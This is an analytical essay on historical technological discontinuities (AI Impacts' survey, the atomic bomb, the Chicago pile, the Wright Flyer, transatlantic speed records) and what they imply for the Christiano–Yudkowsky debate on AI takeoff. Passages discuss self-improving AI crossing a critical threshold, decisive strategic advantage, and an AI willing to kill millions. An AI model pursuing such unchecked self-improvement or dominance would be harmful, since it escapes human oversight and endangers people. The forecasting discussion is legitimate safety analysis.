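The size of the jump in fibre optics depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) measures a cable by multiplying the amount of data it carries each second by the distance it can carry them. On an ordinary exponential trend, optical fibre was 27 years ahead. But the growth rate had itself been rising exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, no advance was as much as ten years ahead. The researchers chose the second curve because it fitted better.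 They had not done the same for the *Great Eastern*, where they kept the figure of about 400 years even though a better-fitting curve would have cut it to 11 or 13. They also had reason to doubt the fibre jump because their data left out small improvements. The first optical fibres were probably no more than twice as good as the best copper cables of the time, a gain worth about six years.

The researchers also found smooth progress on three measures of particle accelerators. Breech-loading rifles did not raise the record rate of fire, because other guns were already as fast. Book prices fell sharply after the invention of printing, but they had fallen about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The researchers found no jump in either of the two AI trends they examined. Grace's impression was that an invention's fame was only loosely related to whether it caused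 a jump.

### How common the jumps were

The researchers expressed the frequency of large, robust jumps in four ways, each of which divides by something different.

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump during the period studied. Near-duplicates, such as the three records of the tallest structure, do not inflate this figure, because counting by area gives nine out of 21, or 43 percent. Only two of the 12 trends had more than one such jump: the speed of short messages across the Atlantic, from the two cables, and the speed of military loads, from the flight and the missile.

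AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent per year, or one per trend per thousand years. It calculated a yearly rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, which gives a short trend as much weight as a long one. For example, if one trend covers 100 years and another covers 1,000, and each has one jump, their rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent average to 0.55 percent, but pooling the years gives two jumps in 1,100 years, or about 0.18 percent. AI Impacts also reports a rate of about 0.02 percent across all the years of all the metrics, and warns that this depends heavily on how many ancient and poorly recorded years are included.

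On average, 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. This rate depends on how often people set and write down records. A speed record that pilots break every few months will have a lower rate than a series with one entry per century, even if the technology improves in the same way.

On average, 14 percent of a metric's total improvement came in large, robust jumps. In the trends that had at least one such jump, the share was 38 percent. Jumps can therefore be rare and still account for a good part of total improvement.

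### Where the jumps clustered

The researchers also sorted the metrics by kind. A "feature" is a good quality that is not the main purpose of the activity, such as a ship's size. A "performance" measure is close to the purpose itself, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The counts include jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of over ten years | Jumps per trend | Large jumps | Trends with a large jump |
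|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 13% |

Product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps. A plausible reason is that a builder can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did with accuracy and destructive power. This is much harder with a measure that already reflects most of what people want. The pattern fits Christiano's claim that progress is smooth on the metrics people care about, but the evidence for it is thin. Only six trends measured product performance, and cotton ginning was one of them. The count of zero large jumps in this group leaves out the two early gins that seemed to be more than a thousand years ahead. Another three trends were meant to capture overall value,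 including costs. None of them had a jump, but they were among the hardest to measure.

Jumps were also common in the sizes of objects, with more than five per trend. Four of the ten large, robust events involved the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers treated ten trends as linear at some points and exponential at others, and all ten contained jumps. The 20 trends that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. This link may be partly circular, because a jump can make a trend change shape.

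Nine of the ten events happened after 1850. This may reflect faster progress, or just better records, because the researchers did not count a jump as robust when the earlier data were poor. The rate does not seem to have risen since 1800. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size, seven happened by 1960.

In 14 of the 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, a change coincided with a jump, but the faster progress did not always continue. It lasted about a century for the pyramids and about seven years for superconductors at ordinary pressure.

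### Grace's conclusion and the survey's errors

Grace concluded that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but gave that less weight after receiving more good suggestions. The systematic method also found many departures from trend that people would miss by eye, although she was unsure how much they mattered.

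The count of ten depends heavily on her judgement. Twenty-nine events produced large jumps, but she excluded 19 of them because the earlier trend was too unclear. Another researcher with the same data might have excluded more or fewer. Much of the data came from Wikipedia and other secondary sources that the team did not check thoroughly.

There are also small errors, though correcting them would not turn any large jump into ordinary progress. Grace's article gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. AI Impacts dates the printing press to 1492, about forty years too late. Grace lists the first intercontinental missile under 1958, although she also describes a successful Soviet test in August 1957. She gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) lists a balloon at 7,280 metres, or four and a half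 miles, in 1803. In January 2023 the organisation added a note to its work on telecommunications, acknowledging uncorrected errors that it said probably do not affect the conclusion.

Grace also listed questions for others to take up, including how the sizes of all the steps in a trend, both small and large, are distributed. If the sizes follow a recognisable pattern, the ordinary steps could help to show how likely a very large one is, even in a trend that has not yet had one.

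## Nuclear weapons as a precedent

The atomic bomb is the one entry on the survey's list that both Christiano and Yudkowsky treated as a large jump. They still drew opposite lessons from it, partly because a large jump on a metric and a decisive advantage over all rivals can each occur without the other. The *Great Eastern* was about four hundred years ahead of the trend in ship size but gave Britain no power over other countries. Conversely, a reader of one of Christiano's posts pointed out that giving one side an extra four years' progress in tanks, fighter aircraft or code-breaking would have changed the outcome of the Second World War. That lead would not have appeared as a jump on a graph, because the two rivals would have been at different points on the same curve.

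Yudkowsky's forecast about AI depends on both a leap in ability and a system that nobody can resist afterward. The atomic bomb was certainly a leap, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power per unit of weight. It is much less clear whether it also provided a decisive advantage.

### What the bomb cost

Christiano saw the atomic bomb as the "outer limit" of what looked plausible for AI, a case in which somebody could spend $100 billion on a chance at a decisive advantage. In a discussion with colleagues on 21 September, he said that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, took years and tens of billions of dollars. He first said that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons, then corrected this to about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending. He put the project at a couple of percent of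 the munitions total. He thought it no coincidence that the bomb came from the country spending the most on ways to kill people.

His figure for the project is consistent with the estimates AI Impacts cites, which are $20 billion, from the Brookings Institution, and $26 billion, both in 2014 dollars. The $100 billion figure is four or five times too high as a cost, though a project that took the same share of today's much larger American economy would cost more than $100 billion. The munitions figures are harder to check because Christiano gave no source. If about $23 billion was 2 percent, the total was a little over $1 trillion, which is plausible for a country that spent roughly $4 trillion, in today's money, on the whole war.

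About 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went into building factories and producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium whose atoms split readily enough to explode. This makes the project look like an industry, as Christiano's view requires. But in the conversation with Ngo and Yudkowsky, Bensinger argued that the bomb required rare materials, many scientists and a huge engineering effort because of facts about physics. One person might have built it quietly if the physics had been different. If Bensinger is right, the bomb's cost is weak evidence about the cost of powerful AI, which depends on other facts.

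The timing of the bomb also depended more on a discovery than on money. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, rejected an explanation based on cost. In that explanation, progress is smooth because people take up each project as soon as it becomes worthwhile. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, nobody should come across a fantastic bargain, because somebody would have taken it the year before, when it was merely a good deal. Abrupt gains should therefore come only at a very high price, and the bomb seems to fit. Grace's objection was that a few years before 1945 most physicists did not think such a weapon was possible. Nobody had considered building one and decided that it was too expensive, and governments began to spend heavily as soon as they took the idea seriously. This part of the history supports Yudkowsky's view more than Christiano's.

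### Destruction for the money

Christiano also held that the bomb at first gave an army only modestly more for its money. He said that with a few more years and a few more tens of billions, it would become a significant improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar, "but not totally insane".

AI Impacts' finding of no clear gain in explosive energy per dollar agrees with this, but the evidence is thin. The price of a bomb, $25 million in the money of the time, comes from a story about Charles Sweeney, the pilot who bombed Nagasaki. An admiral supposedly asked him before take-off what the bomb cost, and then told him to get their money's worth. The price of TNT, 44 cents a pound, comes from congressional hearings at the end of the First World War. Grace's post compares the $25 million with $21 million for the same energy in TNT. (The post gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, which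 must be a slip for 20, since 20,000 tons of TNT at 44 cents a pound cost about $18 million.)

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a short post from 2018, Christiano compared weapons by the cost of killing people, a measure closer to what wartime governments were paying for. He took a figure of £5,000, or perhaps $10,000, per firebombing death from a thesis, and assumed that each atomic bomb killed 100,000 people. Killing that many with ordinary bombs would have cost about $1 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, so the two bombs dropped on Japan roughly matched firebombing even if the whole cost of the project is assigned to them. By 1950 the United States had more than a hundred bombs. A hundred at $25 million each come to $2.5 billion, and adding the $2 billion for development gives $45 million a bomb, about a twentieth of the cost of firebombing,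 a difference Christiano called an order of magnitude.

Several of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. Historians' estimates of the dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki together run from about 110,000 to about 210,000, so 100,000 for each bomb is near the top of the range. On the other hand, a pound bought about four dollars during the war, which would double the cost of firebombing if the thesis used wartime pounds. The calculation also assumes that every later bomb would have reached a city as easily as the ones in August 1945. American planners believed by 1950 that nuclear weapons were cheap, and built their forces around them for that reason, but according to Brookings nobody checked whether they were.

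Yudkowsky had expected this sort of argument when he asked whether Christiano would dismiss the bomb too, and he made the case for doing so himself. He said the bomb arguably did not change the outcome of the war and did little that enough conventional weapons could not have done. It worked on Japan partly through a bluff, since the Americans could not really drop one every week. He had in mind a graph of destruction against the whole industry's spending, instead of destruction per bomb.

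AI Impacts' cost comparison already came close to being that graph. A gradualist can reply that value for money governs how quickly people adopt an invention, so a new weapon no cheaper than the old ones leaves others some time to respond. But a measure that makes the atomic bomb look ordinary would be a poor way to judge whether AI will be ordinary, which seems to have been the point of Yudkowsky's sarcasm.

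Explosive energy per dollar also leaves out most of the cost of bombing a city. Grace noted that an atomic bomb needed one plane while an equivalent load of small bombs needed many, and that planes and crews seemed to cost much more than their bombs. In March 1945 about 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people, and five months later one bomber did comparable harm to Hiroshima. Grace generally expected progress to look smoother as the measure got closer to what people care about, but suspected that the bomb might be an exception. One of Christiano's readers suggested counting the time needed to destroy each target, because ordinary bombing took campaigns to do what the atomic bomb did in single missions. The jump would probably be large on that measure.

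Nuclear explosives eventually became cheap. AI Impacts estimated, very roughly, that a 2013 American plan for 3,000 new or refurbished weapons would cost $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about a fortieth of the cost per ton of making one of the early bombs.

### The physics of the jump

Christiano thought even a gradualist had reason to expect a jump from the atomic bomb. In the 2018 post he called the arguments for expecting one much stronger than for any other technology. Matter stores energy in only a few ways, and nuclear energy is enormously denser than chemical energy, with almost nothing in between. Energy density matters unusually much in war but not in power generation, where nuclear energy does not seem to have brought a major jump. A first atomic bomb also has to be expensive and powerful because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas early versions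 of most products are cheap because they are weak or unreliable.

AI Impacts noted that the 7,000-year jump comes mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy and does not seem to depend directly on the chain reaction. Yudkowsky's analogy relies on the chain reaction, so the 7,000-year figure does not apply to it. The analogy involves a different sudden change, which has to be examined separately.

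Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear pile, a reactor of stacked graphite and uranium that physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. In his published commentary with Christiano, he asked whether anybody had built an almost-critical pile before the critical one, and answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." The precursor existed, as gradualists say it should, but its output was not comparable and the world had no time to adjust.

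When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape or get absorbed, and some split further atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Suppose that a radioactive source puts *S* neutrons into the pile. They produce *kS* neutrons in the next generation, *k*²*S* in the one after that, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the series has a finite total:

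*S* + *kS* + *k*²*S* + … = *S* ÷ (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.99, each source neutron leads to 100 neutrons in all, and with *k* at 0.999 it leads to 1,000. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and the reaction no longer needs the source.

| *k* | Total neutrons for each source neutron | Behaviour without the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | Halves about every 7 generations |
| 0.99 | 100 | Halves about every 69 generations |
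| 0.999 | 1,000 | Halves about every 693 generations |
| 1.001 | No limit | Doubles about every 693 generations |
| 1.01 | No limit | Doubles about every 70 generations |
| 2 | No limit | Doubles every generation |

Two nuclear piles with neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical. After 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size in the first pile and grows to about 22,000 times that size in the second. Yudkowsky had this difference in mind when he said that incremental changes in design need not produce smooth changes in output.

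The right-hand column of the table supports Christiano's view more. The speed of growth changes smoothly as *k* passes 1, and a reaction just above the threshold grows as slowly as one just below it dies away. The threshold was real, but when the Chicago pile crossed it on 2 December 1942, the pile produced only about half a watt and had no immediate effect outside the squash court where it was built. The first bomb, which needed a far higher *k* and nearly pure fissile material, exploded 31 months later, after most of the money had been spent.

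Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago also accurately predicted which layer would make the pile critical. The neutron count rises as 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), so its reciprocal falls steadily toward zero as the pile approaches the threshold. The team took measurements as the layers went on, which let them forecast the threshold while the pile was still useless as a source of power.

### From neutrons to self-improving AI

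Yudkowsky compared improvements to an AI to neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement lets the system make, on average, *k* more. Progress depends on human researchers, who act like an outside neutron source, until *k* exceeds 1 and the system can keep improving without them. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI that was mediocre at improving itself to appear perhaps a month, or possibly an hour, before one that was great at it.

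The analogy assumes that one number, *k*, can describe self-improvement, and that later improvements do not become so much harder to find that *k* falls back below 1. It also assumes that *k* rises past 1 quickly in calendar time, but the formula does not determine how quickly. In Chicago it happened within a day because workers were adding graphite and uranium by the layer. It would have taken a year if they had added one block a week.

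The mathematics also supports the gradualist view. A system with a multiplication factor *k* of 0.5 doubles the human researchers' input, and one with a *k* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The neutron source in Chicago was so small that even a thousandfold multiple of it was tiny, but human AI research is a large industry, and ten times as much of it would be hard to miss. Christiano described an AI that makes humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.5, and he expected the world to pass through that stage before anything more extreme.

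Yudkowsky could answer that *k* may rise from a low value to above 1 too fast for anyone to use the intermediate stages, or that an incomplete AI adds almost nothing to research. He took something like the latter view of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, comparing it to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations well but is almost worthless economically because of the rest.

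Christiano objected that slow self-improvement should come first. If some system could improve itself to overwhelming ability in a day, then years earlier there must have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would already have done it. He thought one could plot the time an AI would need on "a nice graph", and guessed that it was halving every year. At that rate, the time would fall from a month to a day in about five years, and from two years to two hours in about thirteen.

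Yudkowsky agreed that a two-year system would come before a two-hour system, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier. Cotra described the difference in terms of the time a system needs, which is infinite for today's systems because they would never get there alone, and which at some point becomes finite. Yudkowsky expected it to fall straight to a small number, while Christiano expected it to fall to a large number and then shrink.

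Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about GPT-3. Yudkowsky did not think it would improve itself if it ran for a billion times longer. Christiano first said that it would just keep writing web pages. A week later he said that with very little engineering it would improve itself, but much more slowly than humans had, and that its computers would break down before it learned to repair them. He had some evidence that a related quantity changed smoothly, since the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition had been halving in a little over a year. Yudkowsky relied mainly on human evolution. Nuclear physics allows both slow and fast crossings of the critical threshold, so it does not settle their disagreement.

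### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

In a 2018 post, Christiano guessed that a two-year lead in nuclear weapons would not have been decisive but that a four-year lead would have been. He considered this much shorter than the lead needed with any other technology, and he asked people who knew the history to correct him. The actual lead was just over four years. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The United States did not disarm or defeat the Soviet Union in that time.

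Some people at the time thought the United States could and should attack the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear arsenal. Readers who replied to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* brought up one of them, the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

Other replies listed practical obstacles. According to AI Impacts, the United States had built nine bombs by the end of its 1946 Pacific tests and had already exploded five of them. American figures declassified decades later put the stockpile at about fifty in mid-1948, and one reader cited the journalist Eric Schlosser's account that most of the bombs were unusable for lack of maintenance. Only slow bombers could deliver them, and the new jet fighters could shoot those bombers down. The Soviet Union had recently survived losing a great deal of territory and much of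 its army to Germany, and it could have responded to the destruction of a few cities by marching into Western Europe. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series of essays on military history, adds that a conventional attack on the Soviet Union was impossible even before the Soviet test, because Soviet forces in Europe were much larger and Western voters did not want another world war. An attack would therefore have had to rely almost entirely on the bombs.

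One reader defended the claim of a decisive advantage by arguing that the stockpile was small because the United States had decided not to use it. A government that meant to dominate the world would have continued wartime production and kept its bombers and bombs ready. It would have needed only enough bombs to make the Soviet government surrender, perhaps a dozen. Another reader doubted that the United States could have stopped everyone else from building bombs. In 1968 the CIA was still saying that Israel might start a weapons programme, although Israel had built a bomb in 1966.

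Nobody can test whether the American nuclear monopoly prevented a war, but it did not make other countries obedient. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. Avey's *Tempting Fate*, a book about why countries without nuclear weapons confront countries that have them, covers several cases, including the Soviet Union, China against the United States, and Egypt against Israel.

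A lead is also less useful to a country that does not know how long the lead will last. Some American planners expected the Soviet bomb to take ten or twenty years. After the first Soviet test, British and American aircraft caught the fallout in paper filters, but according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. The jump that solved the problem of delivery came only in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile, built by the Soviet Union, cut the trip between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, by Grace's figures.

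The bomb is therefore better evidence for jumps than for decisive advantages. The largest leap on any of the survey's modern metrics gave the United States a four-year monopoly and, at most, a chance at a decisive advantage that it declined to take. This may not be reassuring about AI, since bombs took years to produce in quantity, whereas a finished program is easy to copy. The Americans were also held back by their reluctance to kill millions of people, and Yudkowsky feared an AI that would have no such reluctance. In reply to the point about copying, one reader said that an AI would still have to move atoms to do anything really bad, and another said that it could do plenty of harm by moving electrons.

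### Abrupt for whom

One objection to measuring technological jumps is that, with enough archives and hindsight, somebody can find a smooth trend behind almost any change. It may be more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for large groups outside the project developing it, and for the way they make decisions. The physicists in Chicago saw the neutron count rise gradually as layers were added to their reactor, but the people of Hiroshima experienced the result of the same programme in a single morning. Similarly, European ships improved gradually over centuries, but this did not help the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan prepare for them.

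Yudkowsky made a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that a smaller attack, with a tenth of the deaths and a tenth of the coverage, did not have to come the year before, and that even if one had, the world would still have responded all at once.

A gradual AI takeoff gives people time to prepare only if outsiders find out about the weaker systems. Christiano expected them to, because companies would profit from selling each version. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, in which case smooth progress inside a laboratory could look like a sudden jump to outsiders. The Manhattan Project sold nothing and kept its work secret. Japan had no warning, but the Soviet Union had spies in the project and tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

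## The Wright brothers and the impact of first versions

The first atomic bomb used in war destroyed most of a city, while the first aeroplane flight covered only 120 feet. Orville Wright kept the Flyer in the air for 12 seconds near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The longest flight that day covered 852 feet, and then a gust of wind rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

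When Yudkowsky offered the Wright Flyer as a precedent for a sudden arrival of AI, Christiano objected that the plane had to get much better before it mattered. He added that this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight (Christiano et al., exchange of 21 September).

### Two readings of Kitty Hawk

Later that week, in another conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra summarized Christiano's view. Things do happen for a first time, but on a small scale and in poor prototypes, such as the Wright Flyer or GPT-1, an early ancestor of GPT-3. They make a big difference to the world only after a lot of investment and research, as commercial aircraft did in the decades after Kitty Hawk. On this view, Cotra said, the kind of AI that could kill everyone has already had its Kitty Hawk moment, which was no more momentous at the time than the original.

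Yudkowsky replied: "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He did not think anyone in 1900 could have forecast the Flyer by listing the technologies it grew out of and the industries that used them. Historians can later fit it into a grand story about travel, but he knew of nobody at the time who had used such a story to make good predictions. The Flyer could be new without being made of some unprecedented steel that floats. AGI could likewise come from familiar ingredients without being the culmination of a story about earlier AI.

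There is good evidence that the date of the first powered flight was hard to guess. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. But "previous stuff didn't fly" is true only of powered machines carrying a pilot. The brothers' 1902 glider had carried them more than 600 feet in a single glide, five times as far as the Flyer's first flight, and Wilbur described the gliding experiments to a society of engineers in June 1903. Somebody following gliders therefore had a fair chance of predicting the Flyer, which would have been impossible from following railways and steamships.

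Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano were applying the analogy differently. For Yudkowsky, Kitty Hawk corresponds to the arrival of AGI, and the earlier history of travel corresponds to all of AI so far. For Christiano, Kitty Hawk corresponds to something like AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the present boom. The later history of aircraft corresponds to everything since, with the largest effects still ahead. Christiano doesn't see the Flyer as a problem for his view because he expects smooth progress on quantities that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and before 1903 hardly anybody was trying to improve the height reached by powered aeroplanes.

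Facts about aviation can't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because both agreed that the Flyer started working suddenly and took decades to matter. They disagreed about whether today's AI systems are already the equivalent of aeroplanes.

### Signs that would tell the readings apart

The participants spent much of two days looking for events that would help tell the "Paulverse" from the "Eliezerverse", their names for the two worlds. This proved hard because each man thought the present looked just as his own view would predict.

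The participants made the most progress on how much a single idea could improve AI. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if one clever innovation gained as much as quadrupling spending on computing power. If a small team matched the best existing translation system with a tenth of the computing, he would count it as significant evidence against his view. He conceded that the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, seemed to have done something at least that dramatic for translation in 2017. But he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. Cotra suggested that repeated upward breaks in the trends linking a model's size to its performance would also support Yudkowsky's view. Christiano said the same of AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it was still small.

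Yudkowsky also said that if spending on one AI project passed $50 billion, an observer should start to lean weakly toward Christiano's view, and that $10 trillion would be strong evidence for it. Spending has since moved in that direction. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, although that money pays for much more than one model.

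Another of Yudkowsky's suggestions was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A machine proof would be a great feat with little commercial value, so one that came well before economic growth accelerated would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance at one in three that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 40 percent if the end was about five years away and 65 percent if it was further off, and he did not expect the growth to come first.

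A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026, when world growth was far below 7 percent. By Yudkowsky's and Christiano's own numbers, this was at most about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it should shift an observer's beliefs only a little. Christiano had also said on 24 September that an early proof would not be very surprising, because he expected 7 percent growth to come late enough to leave plenty of time for one. Yudkowsky had worried that existing methods might reach the proof while still far from AGI.

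### Whether the Wrights knew a secret

In an exchange published by Christiano and colleagues, Bensinger asked on 23 September what each side thought the Wright brothers had known. He used "secret" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of an important truth that few people know and that gives them an advantage. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky would credit the Wrights with such a secret. He thought Christiano might instead say that everyone knew roughly where to look and that success would not make them rich, so only people with an unusual passion for flying bothered to try.

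Christiano accepted that the Wright brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but he gave two reasons not to expect small discoveries to have large immediate effects, either of which would be enough. The first was that making anything valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he regarded as a strong empirical fact about technology. The second was that larger rewards attract more people, which he thought slightly less reliable. The more people have searched an area, the more work it should take to do much better than they did.

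The history partly supports both sides. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, built a piloted aeroplane with $50,000 from the War Department, but it fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Flyer flew. The Wrights had spent about $1,000. They knew things that Langley's team did not, above all how a pilot could control a machine in the air. But this knowledge earned them very little at first. The US Army did not order an aeroplane from them until 1908, when it paid $25,000.

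A valuable secret can therefore exist alongside a tiny market, and Yudkowsky understood Christiano to allow for this. It is harder to say whether a comparable secret could survive in a crowded and well-funded field. Yudkowsky agreed that most things take a lot of work, but said that Christiano also needed to assume that powerful AI takes $100 billion, that several parties will have invested $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion will already buy large benefits because there are no really large thresholds on the way. He said that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that a core research group often gains little from growing past fifty. The assumption about thresholds can be tested against the later history of flight.

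### How aeroplanes overtook ships

Measured by speed alone, flying improved quite steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and contains only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 miles an hour. Even this jump appears partly because the series includes only aircraft that could take off under their own power. That rule excludes American rocket planes that a bomber carried aloft, and one of these rocket planes had flown at about 1,600 miles an hour in 1953.

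Grace gives the Flyer's top speed as about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Even if the Flyer could have kept up that speed across the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only very short distances, and aeroplane speeds did not count toward the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could fly the shortest non-stop route, which is about 1,600 miles.

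Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next sixteen years. In 1919, with a newspaper offering a cash prize, the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, or 122 miles an hour, around four times the speed of the best liner. Their flight was the 351-year jump on the survey's list.

The mechanism can produce a jump without any sudden improvement in the machines. Suppose two technologies compete for a speed record, and the newer one may enter only when its range reaches a fixed distance. The older technology sets the record until then, and the record jumps to the newer one's speed when it enters, so a longer wait produces a bigger jump.

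By a rough calculation, this explains nearly 300 of the 351 years. Korzekwa of AI Impacts estimates in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that steamships took about fifty years to double their crossing speed. With the record at 30 miles an hour in 1909, that is a gain of about 0.3 miles an hour each year. Aeroplanes went from 30 to 122 miles an hour in sixteen years, a gain of nearly 6 each year. Each year that they lacked the range for the crossing therefore added about 18 years to the jump. Sixteen such years, added to the Flyer's six-year lead, give the total of nearly 300.

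AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts five jumps since 1841 in the speed at which a weapon could cross the ocean, each equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

| Year | Craft | Speed (knots) | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
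| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

Steamship companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and their records came close together with only one small jump. In its separate study of passenger crossings, AI Impacts takes this as weak support for the idea that jumps happen on metrics that get less attention. That would fit Christiano's view. But the 1919 jump came on the same metric that shipping companies had competed on for eighty years, and their efforts did nothing to prevent it, because the aeroplane was improving outside their industry. A crowded industry can therefore progress smoothly until a technology from outside overtakes it.

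On the other hand, the aeroplane had been improving in public since the Wrights' demonstrations of 1908, and the newspaper had announced its prize in 1913. The jump also had little immediate effect on travel. Alcock and Brown's aeroplane crash-landed in an Irish bog, and regular transatlantic passenger services by aeroplane began only in 1939, twenty years after the jump. One would expect such a delay from Cotra's third step.

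### The missile that a forecaster could have seen coming

The jump of 1957 came from the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, and here the threshold fixed the speed as well. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can only go a long way if it is going fast. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*² ÷ *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is *v* ÷ √2, so

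horizontal speed = √(*g* × *R* ÷ 2)

This gives a speed of about 7,000 knots over the 1,600 miles of the shortest Atlantic crossing, where the fastest aeroplane had averaged 288. AI Impacts calculated that the jump would have been less than a century only if the missile had flown slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

A jump was unavoidable only because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes. If aeroplanes had kept pace, they would already have been crossing at thousands of knots. The figure of 500 years also assumes a straight-line trend. With an exponential trend through the 1919 and 1945 records, the same missile would be a jump of about 80 years, which is still large but too small to keep it on the list of ten.

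Grace points out that somebody watching both trends could have predicted what happened. They didn't need to foresee a new idea, because rocket speeds were already rising and they could use physics to calculate the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent. The German V-2 of 1944 already flew about 200 miles at around 3,500 miles an hour. Speed grows with the square root of range, so a rocket with eight times that range needed a little less than three times the speed.

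Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases. He thought that trend-watchers do well when a quantity follows a steady trend, people know for certain what reaching some point on it will mean, and that point is not far off. The missile met all three conditions. AI may meet only the first, since many test scores and costs follow steady trends but nobody has an equation for the score or cost at which a system can run a research programme by itself. If such a threshold exists, AI could resemble the aeroplane of 1910, improving for years with little effect on the outcome people care about until it gains one missing ability. A gradualist would reply that aeroplanes had uses before they could cross an ocean, and that companies will sell AI for less demanding tasks before it can run research by itself.

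### How good first versions usually were

Korzekwa looked for patterns in the practical value of major new capabilities, such as flight, the laser, penicillin and the transistor, instead of jumps on graphs. The most striking pattern is that the first version is "almost always terrible". The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. The 1858 telegraph cable and the 1919 flight are also examples, even though both are among the survey's ten largest clear jumps, which shows that a first version can be centuries ahead on one metric and still be almost useless.

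According to Korzekwa, people reach a milestone by improving the one or two qualities it requires and sacrificing the rest. For example, a bomber that has to cross an ocean carries fewer bombs to make room for fuel. Theodore Maiman built the first laser by choosing a design that was easier to get working than his rivals' designs, which had clearer practical uses.

This partly answers a question Bensinger had asked a few months earlier. He could not see what physical mechanism would make first versions weak as a general law, since the laws of physics don't refer to impact. He thought a prototype's power depends on the details of how flight, a chain reaction or general intelligence works. Shah replied that a pattern that holds across many fields probably has some cause, even if nobody has identified it. He said nobody would have predicted anything special from the first conventional bomb able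 to demolish a football stadium, but nuclear weapons used entirely new physics. He doubted that AGI involved anything comparable.

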